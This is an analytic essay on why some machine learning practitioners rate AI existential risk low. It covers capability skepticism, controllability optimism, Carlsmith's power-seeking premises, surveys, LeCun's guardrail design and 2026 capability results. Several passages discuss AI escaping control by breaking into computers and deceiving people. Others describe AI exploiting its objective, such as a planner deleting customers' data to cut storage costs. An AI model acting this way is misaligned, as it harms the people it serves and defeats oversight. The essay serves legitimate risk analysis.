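# Why some machine learning practitioners rate AI risk as low: doubt about capability and confidence in control

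## Two different reasons for a low estimate

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree enormously about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. In May 2023 many prominent AI scientists signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, cites estimates as far apart as 99%, from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and effectively zero, from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. Some machine learning practitioners, the people who build or research AI systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, give estimates close to LeCun's.

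Suppose two practitioners each put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the same period at 1%. The first thinks there is a 2% chance that AI capable of causing one will arrive in that time, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does (2% × 50% = 1%). The second puts the chance of arrival at 80% and the chance of catastrophe if it arrives at 1.25% (80% × 1.25% = 1%). They reach the same final number but differ by a factor of forty on each of the two questions behind it, in opposite directions. The first practitioner's estimate is low because he doubts that dangerous AI will arrive soon, and the second's is low because she thinks its arrival will very probably go well enough. If such AI arrived early, his estimate would rise towards 50%, while hers would barely change.

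### The three factors

Both practitioners reason along the same chain, which with one more link in it looks like this:

risk = P(dangerous capability by a date) × P(loss of control, given dangerous capability) × P(catastrophe, given loss of control)

Dangerous capability is the level of ability at which an AI system could cause a catastrophe if nobody controlled it. A system could reach that level without thinking like a person or outperforming people at everything. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off such a system. The catastrophe factor is the probability that, after a loss of control, AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rather than do damage from which people recover.

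Each of these probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so they can be multiplied even though the steps influence one another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point about a similar decomposition. The paper also warns that such a product covers only one branch. Humanity might instead lose its power gradually, without a catastrophe, and a total estimate has to include that possibility unless its probability is set at zero. The product also leaves out deliberate misuse. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) expresses little fear of AI wiping out humanity but a good deal of fear of people who use AI to oppress and kill others. The three factors don't cover that danger, so a practitioner who arrives at 1% this way has estimated only the risk from loss of control.

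The date matters because the capability factor can only rise as the date moves further out. Someone may consistently give dangerous capability a 2% chance by 2035 and a 70% chance by 2100, and his risk estimates for those dates will differ accordingly. Franzen reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. A colleague who put the chance at 1% would disagree with him if she meant the next decade, and disagree even more if she meant the century. The date also affects the control factor, but less predictably, because extra years before dangerous capability arrives help only if someone uses them to work out how to control it.

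The product is low if any of its three factors is low. *Capability skepticism* is the view that AI able to cause a catastrophe by escaping human control will not arrive soon, or not by present methods. People who hold this view assign a low capability factor. *Controllability optimism* is the view that AI will stay under human control even when it is capable enough to be dangerous without it, which leads to a low control factor. The *resilience ground*, which gets less attention, is the view that even uncontrolled AI would not manage to kill or permanently disempower humanity. It lowers only the catastrophe factor.

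The two practitioners' figures of 50% and 1.25% are for *conditional risk*, the probability of catastrophe assuming that dangerous capability has arrived. This merges the control factor with the catastrophe factor, which is fine for comparing these two people but hides why an estimate is low. A conditional risk of 1.25% may come from a 2.5% chance of losing control and a 50% chance of catastrophe afterwards, in which case the person trusts the engineers. It may also come from a 50% chance of losing control and a 2.5% chance of catastrophe afterwards, in which case the person expects the engineers to fail half the time and trusts the rest of the world to cope. The practitioner with the 1.25% estimate is optimistic about control, so she trusts the engineers.

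### A published chain with six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a similar factorisation in 2021. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* broke the path to an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Carlsmith did not group the premises, but they fit the three factors fairly well.

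| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks which bring power, makes plans, and understands how power works | 65% | Capability |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Capability |
| It is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Control |
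| Some deployed systems do seek power, with damage above $1 trillion or so | 65% | Control |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | Catastrophe |
| That disempowerment amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | Catastrophe |

The product of the premises is about 5%. Multiplied in pairs, they give 52% for capability, 26% for control and 38% for catastrophe. Because Carlsmith's fairly low estimate is the product of three moderate ones, a person can reach it without being very skeptical about capability or very optimistic about control. An appendix compresses the argument to three premises (65%, 35% and 20%) and again reaches about 5%.

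Carlsmith points out that the figure is for 2070, and that it would be higher for a later date or if sufficiently advanced systems were assumed to exist. If the first premise is taken as given, the remaining five multiply to nearly 8%. His estimates were tentative. Low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and by May 2022 he had raised his own estimate above 10%. Hubinger's threshold is also 10%, but Carlsmith's estimate covers a period nearly five times as long and an outcome broader than extinction.

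Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios require a long sequence of if-thens, and that a failure at any step prevents the doomsday. Carlsmith warns that splitting an argument into many premises can make the estimate too low. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total. The conclusion may also come true by a route that skips one of the premises, which makes the product a lower bound. But he concedes that using very few steps can hide how many things have to go wrong together.

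He also cautions that people find it hard to imagine the earlier premises being true when they judge the later ones. This ought to worry the capability skeptic in the example, whose 50% applies only to a world that he thinks has a one-in-fifty chance of coming about within the period. He has had little reason to think carefully about that world, so he has probably given less thought to the 50% than to his other estimates, even though it would matter most if he were wrong about capability.

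### The 2016 survey of AAAI fellows

A dispute in 2016 shows how easily a belief about capability can be mistaken for a belief about safety. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to the attention the philosopher Nick Bostrom had won with his book *Superintelligence*, and decided to poll the experts. That March the AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers it had honoured for long and significant contributions. The survey's one question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, defined in Bostrom's terms as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

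AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 replies, a response rate of 41%. No respondents chose the next 10 years, six (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose "more than 25 years", and 20 (25%) chose "never".

Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with a subtitle saying that few of the people who should know "believe AI is a threat to humanity". He reached this conclusion by combining the last two groups and treating anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* (2025) gives the combined figure as 92% and reproduces three of the fellows' comments. One fellow expected superintelligence to take centuries, another pointed to the millions of years of evolution behind the human brain, and the third called Bostrom a professional scaremonger. None of the three commented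 on whether people could control a superintelligence.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had asked experts when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the field's best-known worriers as unconcerned. The two sides did not dispute the figures. Dafoe and Russell cite the same 67.5%, and add that Etzioni could as well have combined it with the 7.5% and run the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. They also compared his reasoning with dismissing climate change because the worst of it lies decades ahead, which few people would do.

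Dafoe and Russell pointed to a better survey, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which asked experts separately about dates and outcomes. The poll predates Etzioni's, although this version of the paper went online much later. By Dafoe and Russell's account, more than half of the respondents thought it would take more than 25 years for the chance of human-level AI to reach even 50%. More than half also saw at least a 15% chance that its effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe. So both beliefs were common in the same group of experts. The 15% is a weaker result than it looks, however, because "on balance bad" includes many outcomes short of existential catastrophe, and the figure does not separate the two.

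Dafoe and Russell's logic was right, but Etzioni's data could have supported a narrower claim about risk within a fixed period. The risk up to a given date cannot exceed the probability of dangerous capability by that date. A fellow who was sure that nothing dangerous would exist for 25 years could therefore put the risk for those years near zero, whatever he thought about control, but his estimate would not apply to later years. The survey did not quite establish even this narrower claim, because it was about superintelligence, which is a much higher bar than dangerous capability. An AI system might be able to do catastrophic damage long before it surpassed the best humans in practically every field. The 20 fellows who answered "never" came closest to a low estimate with no time limit, but their answer was also only about superintelligence.

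Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting a fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that his article offered "unique data" on the risk of AI. He did not address the difference between when superintelligence might arrive and how dangerous it would be.

Oren Etzioni seems to have held views on both capability and control. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular dystopian vision goes wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". That is a claim about how very capable AI would behave, and whether it is true doesn't depend on when such AI arrives. He later returned to timing. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, summarises a piece in which he listed warning signs that human-level AI was close, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. Yet he polled his colleagues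 only on timing and reported the answer as if it settled the overall risk.

### How the usual classifications sort the objections

Yampolskiy's paper contains what he believes is the first taxonomy of objections to AI risk. Two of its six categories, objections about priorities and technical objections, bear most directly on low estimates, and at first sight they match the two reasons. Under priorities, Yampolskiy lists two objections based on doubt about capability. One, "Too Far", is that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, and the other is that no obvious path leads to it from current AI. Some of the technical objections are reasons to expect control to hold, namely that AI can be just a tool, that people can always turn it off, and that a drive for self-preservation will not appear unless somebody programs it in, which is LeCun's argument.

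The match does not go much further. "Superintelligence is Impossible" is the most extreme form of capability skepticism, yet Yampolskiy files it under technical objections, alongside the objection that people could switch a dangerous AI off. The same category includes the objection that superintelligence would probably not be catastrophic, which, as he describes it, rests partly on resilience and partly on a belief that people could correct the system in time. The priorities category includes the expectation of a "soft takeoff", a gradual rise in ability that leaves years to prepare. Someone who relies on that may expect dangerous AI fairly soon and be counting on those years to get control right. The category also includes the view that other problems matter more, which is compatible with any estimate of the risk. Yampolskiy was sorting objections to work on AI safety, and a person can object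 to that work for reasons unrelated to the probability of harm.

Later classifications group objections in ways that do not match these factors. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, a longer survey under the same title, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort objections by the type of mistake they see in them, with headings for uncertainty, priorities, impossibility and illusions about time. The last heading includes a remark by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that AI systems will probably fail in smaller ways before they fail in ways that threaten extinction, and that people will learn from the smaller failures. Shah's point is about correction, so it would lower the control factor even if dangerous capability were due next year. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) selects three arguments, one of which, the "distraction argument", is about what deserves public attention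 and implies no particular probability.

Yampolskiy observes that people who think superintelligence is impossible will typically agree that it could do harm if it did exist. This exactly matches the practitioner with the 2% and the 50%. Yampolskiy quotes Russell, who compares this position to a bus driver who heads for a cliff as fast as he can with all of humanity on board, and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of gas before it gets there.

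## The view that dangerous AI is not close

Russell's bus driver has one assurance for his passengers, that the gas will run out. People who doubt that dangerous AI is close make at least four different claims, often in the same breath, and evidence against one may have no bearing on the others:

- *Never*: no machine will reach the necessary ability at any date. A quarter of the AAAI fellows who answered Etzioni in 2016 thought so about superintelligence.
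- *Not by present methods*: today's approach, above all the large language model, cannot get there however big the models grow, so somebody must first invent something else.
- *Not soon*: the ability lies decades away, whatever the method.
- *Missing ingredient*: AI is already very good at the tasks people set it, but a catastrophe would take some further ability that it lacks.

The claims *not by present methods* and *not soon* are the easiest to confuse. One researcher can think language models are a dead end but expect something to replace them within five years. Another can think present methods will produce dangerous AI, but only after fifty years of faster chips. The first researcher has no reason to think dangerous AI is unlikely by 2040, even if she is right about language models.

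In each claim, "the necessary ability" should mean dangerous capability. Most skeptics, like Etzioni in his survey, use a higher threshold, usually human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun has made the fullest technical case that present methods will not lead to dangerous AI. He developed the convolutional networks behind much of computer vision and spent 12 years as chief AI scientist at Meta, then left to found AMI Labs. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised about $1 billion to build the alternative he recommends. He still rates the risk as effectively zero, judging by the headline of *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). Some steps in his argument are much stronger than others.

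One argument for this view starts with how a language model produces text. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each run sends the text once through a fixed stack of layers, so the next token of a hard proof gets about as much computation as the next token of a shopping list. In his September 2026 keynote at ECCV, a computer vision conference, Yann LeCun called this process a mere reaction, with no reasoning inside the network while it produces a token. 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* is an edited Chinese version of the keynote.

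He granted that models compensate by writing out far more tokens than the answer needs, a practice known as chain of thought. This is a large concession, because it means the computation per problem has no fixed limit even though the computation per token is fixed. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of working before it answers has made 50,000 passes, and each pass could use the tokens from earlier passes.

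LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through her eyes as all the public text on the internet contains. He puts that text at about 30 trillion tokens, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which a person would need some 400,000 years to read. About two million nerve fibres run from the child's eyes to her brain, and each carries around one byte per second. The published version of the talk gives her waking time as 60,000 hours, which is more than four years contain. At 11 hours a day, she has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and has received a little over 10¹⁴ bytes, which matches LeCun's total.

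LeCun's comparison does not establish his conclusion that text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. It shows that text provides no more data than sight, but text could still contain enough information. Much of what a child sees repeats what the child saw a moment earlier, so a byte of visual data may teach less than a byte of a physics textbook. Children born blind also develop human-level intelligence without any of the visual data in his calculation.

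LeCun has a better reason for thinking that the physical world is different. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token because the list of tokens is finite. But if a camera is pointed at the corner of a room, the next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, and the current frame doesn't determine that. LeCun therefore regards predicting pixels as a false problem. In Seoul in October, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that word prediction does very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. If he is right, language models should be strong on problems that consist entirely of symbols and weak on problems that symbols only describe.

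For the last step, planning, LeCun wants AI systems to have a *world model*, which predicts how a possible action would change the present state of the world. A system could then compare actions before taking them and choose a sequence that reaches its goal. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost none of today's agents, the systems that act as well as answer, can predict the outcomes of their actions. He added that acting without this ability "might be dangerous".

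Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk Yann LeCun gave in Paris in February 2025, in which he listed what AI still lacks: world models learned from sensory input, consistent memory, the ability to plan actions, and reasoning. He also asked for systems that are controllable by design, which is part of his argument about control. His proposed approach is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which ignores unpredictable details and predicts only an abstract summary of what comes next. Its developers trained one version, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then direct robot arms in two unfamiliar laboratories to pick up objects and put them down, which is still some way from what a household robot would need to do.

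LeCun measures intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. A 17-year-old learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but engineers with billions of hours of recorded driving still have not built a car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026) reports that at a summit in India in February 2026, he asked why systems that pass the bar exam and win mathematical olympiads have not led to domestic robots, and concluded that the field is "missing something big".

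He is much less definite about dates. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Asked in India about superintelligence, he replied "Possibly not in mine", evidently meaning his lifetime. He does not say it will never arrive, and his company is trying to develop the capabilities that language models lack. If it succeeds, the flaws of language models will no longer be a reason for a low capability factor, because a different kind of system will have those capabilities.

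Other leading practitioners reject LeCun's premise. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist at OpenAI, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. His position gives him as large a stake in prediction as LeCun has in world models.

### What AAAI's panel asked, and whom

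Many researchers share LeCun's doubts about present methods. The best-known figure comes from the presidential panel on the future of AI research convened by AAAI (2025), the society whose fellows Etzioni had polled nine years earlier. The panel brought together 24 experienced researchers and surveyed 475 people, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI, and that the sample was 67% academic and 19% corporate. The panel's list of weaknesses overlaps a good deal with LeCun's and includes long-term planning, continual learning, memory of past episodes, causal reasoning and a grasp of physical reality.

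The 76% result supports only the claim that present methods will not reach AGI. The question set no date, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new approach to reach AGI by 2030. It also asked about AGI, not dangerous capability. "Current approaches" meant those of early 2025 or before, and it is hard to say how much of the work since then counts as scaling them up. Models now go through a second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits that stage with teaching them to solve science problems and write code. Respondents who answered "unlikely" could therefore argue that the labs have since changed the method, which those who answered "likely" could dispute.

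Most of these respondents still gave weight to AI's risks. Given the choice, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. According to the same report's chapter on ethics and safety, which Russell co-chaired, the field lacks the technical and regulatory mechanisms to deal with risks that are growing more urgent.

### Klainerman on solving problems and inventing concepts

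The most careful recent defence of the *missing ingredient* view is *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), by Sergiu Klainerman, a Princeton mathematician known for his work on the stability of black holes. Klainerman knows at first hand what mathematical research involves, but he is not a machine learning practitioner, so his essay is not evidence of what practitioners believe. He wrote it in October, when OpenAI had just released hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts and many mathematicians feared for their profession.

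He argues that famous open problems suit AI particularly well, because mathematicians have already formulated the question, developed the concepts and built up methods that a machine can search and combine. Inventing the concepts is a different activity. Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois then explained why, by relating the question to the symmetries of an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have almost forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's theory transformed algebra. By this standard, a machine could settle every existing conjecture without doing what Galois did.

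Klainerman doubts that training could produce such concepts. People supply the objective, such as predicting the next token or winning a reward, and he asks what objective would lead a system to discover calculus, evolution or quantum mechanics. He also thinks the written record is of little help, because it preserves ideas only after somebody has put them into words and leaves out the thinking that produced them.

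Klainerman's second argument is about self-improvement, the process by which AI is supposed to design better AI at an accelerating rate. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own coding software and tests the changes, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its underlying language model. In all of these examples, he notes, people designed the framework and chose the objectives and tests. He compares this with the attempt to create life from ordinary chemicals, in which researchers have made many of the parts but, after seventy years, cannot get them to sustain one another.

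The challenge about objectives has a fairly good answer. Natural selection favoured creatures that left descendants, not creatures that could discover calculus, yet it produced brains that eventually discovered it. Klainerman concedes that optimisation can yield unexpected abilities "within a prescribed space of possibilities", and nobody knows how large that space is for present systems. The comparison with synthetic life shows how such a project could stall, but it is not evidence that this one will, since engineers in many other fields did get the parts to work together.

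A harder problem for Klainerman's argument is that a system that escaped control would not obviously need to invent new concepts, as Galois did, to be dangerous. It would need to break into computers, obtain money, deceive people and keep a plan going, and people already do all of this with existing concepts. If he is right, AI will not soon set off a runaway cycle of improvement, which removes one important route to catastrophe. But Klainerman himself writes that failures of control matter, and that such dangers do not require a machine with ambitions of its own.

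### The results of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Klainerman says as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, using many millions of dollars' worth of computing. They constructed solutions that break down when an external force acts on the fluid. Klainerman finds the result technically impressive but thinks we learn little about real fluids from it, because the solutions are highly unphysical and most probably unstable.

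On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

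The same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, updated its measurements of *time horizons*. A model's time horizon here is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is close to the 24 hours Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year. By March, she thought that forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

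The doubling time is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Each doubling of the time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so models could cross that range with little improvement in ability. Difficulty rises steadily with task length above 30 minutes, where recent gains have occurred.

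METR also tested models on work that calls for judgment, and they did badly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of their designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The fourth result concerns *pretraining*, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. On 22 November Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual,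 GPT-3.5's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found a sharp bend in OpenAI's data on 13 models. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February it has fallen at about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once losses reach about 0.70 to 0.68. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Anthropic's losses have been falling too, as Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, showed on 4 December.

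### What the results do to each claim

The loss data refute one popular version of the *not by present methods* view, that further pretraining no longer improves models. In September, the editors introducing LeCun's keynote still asserted that the returns from pretraining were visibly diminishing. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, drew the opposite conclusion as soon as the data appeared. The mathematics refutes another version, that a system built on a language model can only rearrange solutions people have already found, because nobody had already found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

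LeCun's version still stands because none of the four results tests it. OpenAI measured loss on code, and he expects prediction to work for code and mathematics. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), which appeared ten days after the Riemann proof, he still holds that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. He may be right, but his claim now concerns the physical world and implies little about what AI can do through a computer. The leading systems also learn from rewards, so a limit on training with text alone does not necessarily apply to them.

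Of the skeptics' claims, the claim that dangerous AI is not close has been weakened most. It relies on an intuition that something is decades away, and the past year's results have tested that intuition on problems that the best human minds had failed to solve for generations. Anyone who would have called a machine-found proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 absurd now has to explain why the same intuition should be trusted about dangerous capability. The results do not refute the claim, however, because none of them is itself a dangerous capability, and proofs that a computer can check are unusually well suited to training by reward.

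Skeptics can reply with evidence that benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task-completion time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about using AI in their own research. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also notes that agents score substantially lower when graders judge the work as a whole instead of applying an automatic test.

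A factor of 33 is only about five doublings. If horizons in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, they would lag the extrapolations by about 18 months, which is too short a delay to support a forecast of decades. More importantly, Naam observes that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and the view that dangerous AI is not close will regain some strength.

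The strength of the *missing ingredient* argument now depends on which ingredient skeptics name. They can no longer say that AI lacks originality in solving a stated problem. Lack of persistence is also becoming harder to claim. A model that completes a 27-hour task has to break it into parts, notice its own errors and change course, so it is hard to maintain that such systems do no planning at all. METR's own evidence suggests that models still seem to show little judgment in open-ended work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed METR's more creative tests, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised that the models did poorly on them.

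Klainerman's argument still holds for both of his ingredients, but less firmly for self-improvement. The autumn's proofs answered questions that people had asked, so they do not show that AI can found a new field. On self-improvement, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's study of Anthropic, which found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. This is more than the isolated components Klainerman allows for, but it falls short of the self-sustaining process he describes because people still direct the work. Outsiders cannot check the finding closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of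 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

The results remove one common reason for believing that dangerous AI will never arrive, which was a list of feats that machines were supposed never to manage. They can't disprove the claim itself, because it covers all future time.

### When moving the threshold is fair

When an AI result contradicts a skeptic's claim, the skeptic can abandon the claim or narrow it. A skeptic who learns that the claim was too broad should narrow it, though doing so is often seen as evasive. The narrower claim should be judged by whether it still rules out some possible results and whether the skeptic had a reason for it besides avoiding the contradiction.

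LeCun does fairly well on both counts. In February 2026, months before the proofs, he listed olympiad mathematics among the things present systems can do. He has a theory of why AI should master mathematics before driving, and he names things no machine does yet, such as clearing a table and loading a dishwasher as a ten-year-old can. He would be plainly wrong if a system built mainly on a language model learned to do that in an unfamiliar kitchen after a few tries.

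Klainerman's position is harder to test. He did not change his standard after the Riemann proof. He had already written in October that even correct proofs of such problems would not justify the larger predictions. But he does not say what a machine would have to produce to convince him that it had invented a concept. He does say that proving fluid flow stays smooth for all starting conditions outside some exceptional set is far beyond both people and AI at present. If AI proved this, however, it would have solved another problem posed by people, which by his own reasoning would prove nothing about concepts. He also expects that, for the foreseeable future, people and not AI agents will make the major improvements in AI that require new ideas. That prediction could more easily be proved wrong, and the leading laboratories will find out whether it holds, if they don't know already.

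A skeptic can avoid the suspicion by fixing the threshold in advance, as Etzioni did with his warning signs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends this to governments and proposes two triggers for revising long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. If METR's measure doubled every 3.6 months, it would rise from 27 hours to 80 hours, or two working weeks, in less than six months, though only at 50% reliability and on tasks with checkable answers. A skeptic who thinks such tasks are too tidy to count should say now which projects would count.

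The threshold becomes empty when no set of achievements could meet it. The claim that AI falls short may still be true as a thesis about the nature of intelligence, but it does not rule out any particular ability, including the ability to cause harm, so it cannot justify a low capability factor. A clear threshold can also be in the wrong place. LeCun's dishwasher is a good test of whether machines understand the physical world, but a system that fails it might still be able to take over a computer network.

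## The view that capable AI will stay under control

Controllability optimists can accept everything that AI did in the autumn of 2026 and still put the risk near zero. An AI system that can take over a computer network causes a catastrophe only if nobody stops it, and optimists have four reasons to expect that somebody would. Engineers may be able to build limits into the system's design, or train it to behave. Companies, regulators and ordinary security may keep it from gaining enough power to matter. The system may also have no reason to resist control.

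The range of AI capability that each argument covers matters as much as whether the argument is right. An argument that holds for AI about as capable as a good engineer may fail for AI far more capable than any engineer. If it does, it supports a low estimate of risk only until the more capable AI arrives.

### Limits built into the design

LeCun (2023) divides the kind of system he wants to build, which he calls *objective-driven AI*, into six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, and short-term memory stores earlier states with their costs. The world model predicts what would happen next. The cost module turns a predicted state into a number, which he labels "discomfort", and the actor searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes it. The configurator adjusts the other five modules to suit the task.

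In simplified symbols, the system starts from a state s₀ and chooses actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on in order to

minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(sₙ), where sₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ), subject to G(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step

W is the world model and C is the cost. G is a guardrail, a function that stays at or below zero while the predicted state is acceptable. Suppose a household robot must carry a kettle across a kitchen, and G measures how close boiling water comes to a person. Before the robot moves, the actor proposes the straight route, the world model predicts that the kettle will pass just above a child's head, G goes above zero, and the actor rejects that plan and searches for another.

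The system optimises its actions afresh for each task, while its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can stay the same. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable, meaning the system can calculate how a small change in one module's input would change the final cost. The actor can therefore start with a poor plan and improve it gradually. Engineers could also include the limit in C as an extra cost, but unlike a strict constraint, that cost could be outweighed by a large enough gain elsewhere.

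In an interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun said an objective-driven system "can do nothing else but accomplish this objective subject to the guardrails", and called the design safe by construction. A language model has no place for such guardrails. Its objective comes from the prompt, and how it interprets the prompt depends entirely on its training, which LeCun considers a very weak specification.

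The obvious objection is that somebody has to write C and G correctly. Suppose a company tells such a system to cut its storage bill, on condition that no customer loses data. The system could close customers' accounts and then delete their files, since they would no longer be customers. Simple programs already exploit gaps of this kind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Kapoor and his Princeton colleague Arvind Narayanan, describes a boat-racing program that learned to circle one spot, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the race. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimists, but they single out training a system to maximise one objective over a long period as notorious for such failures. LeCun's planner works differently, but it also optimises one explicit number.

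The guardrail also applies only to states that the world model predicts, so a plan passes if the model wrongly predicts that it is harmless. A planner that searches thousands of options for the best-scoring one will tend to find plans whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably, and a more powerful planner will find more of them. The world models LeCun favours are designed to leave out details that they cannot predict, so engineers would have to make sure that they don't leave out anything a guardrail depends on.

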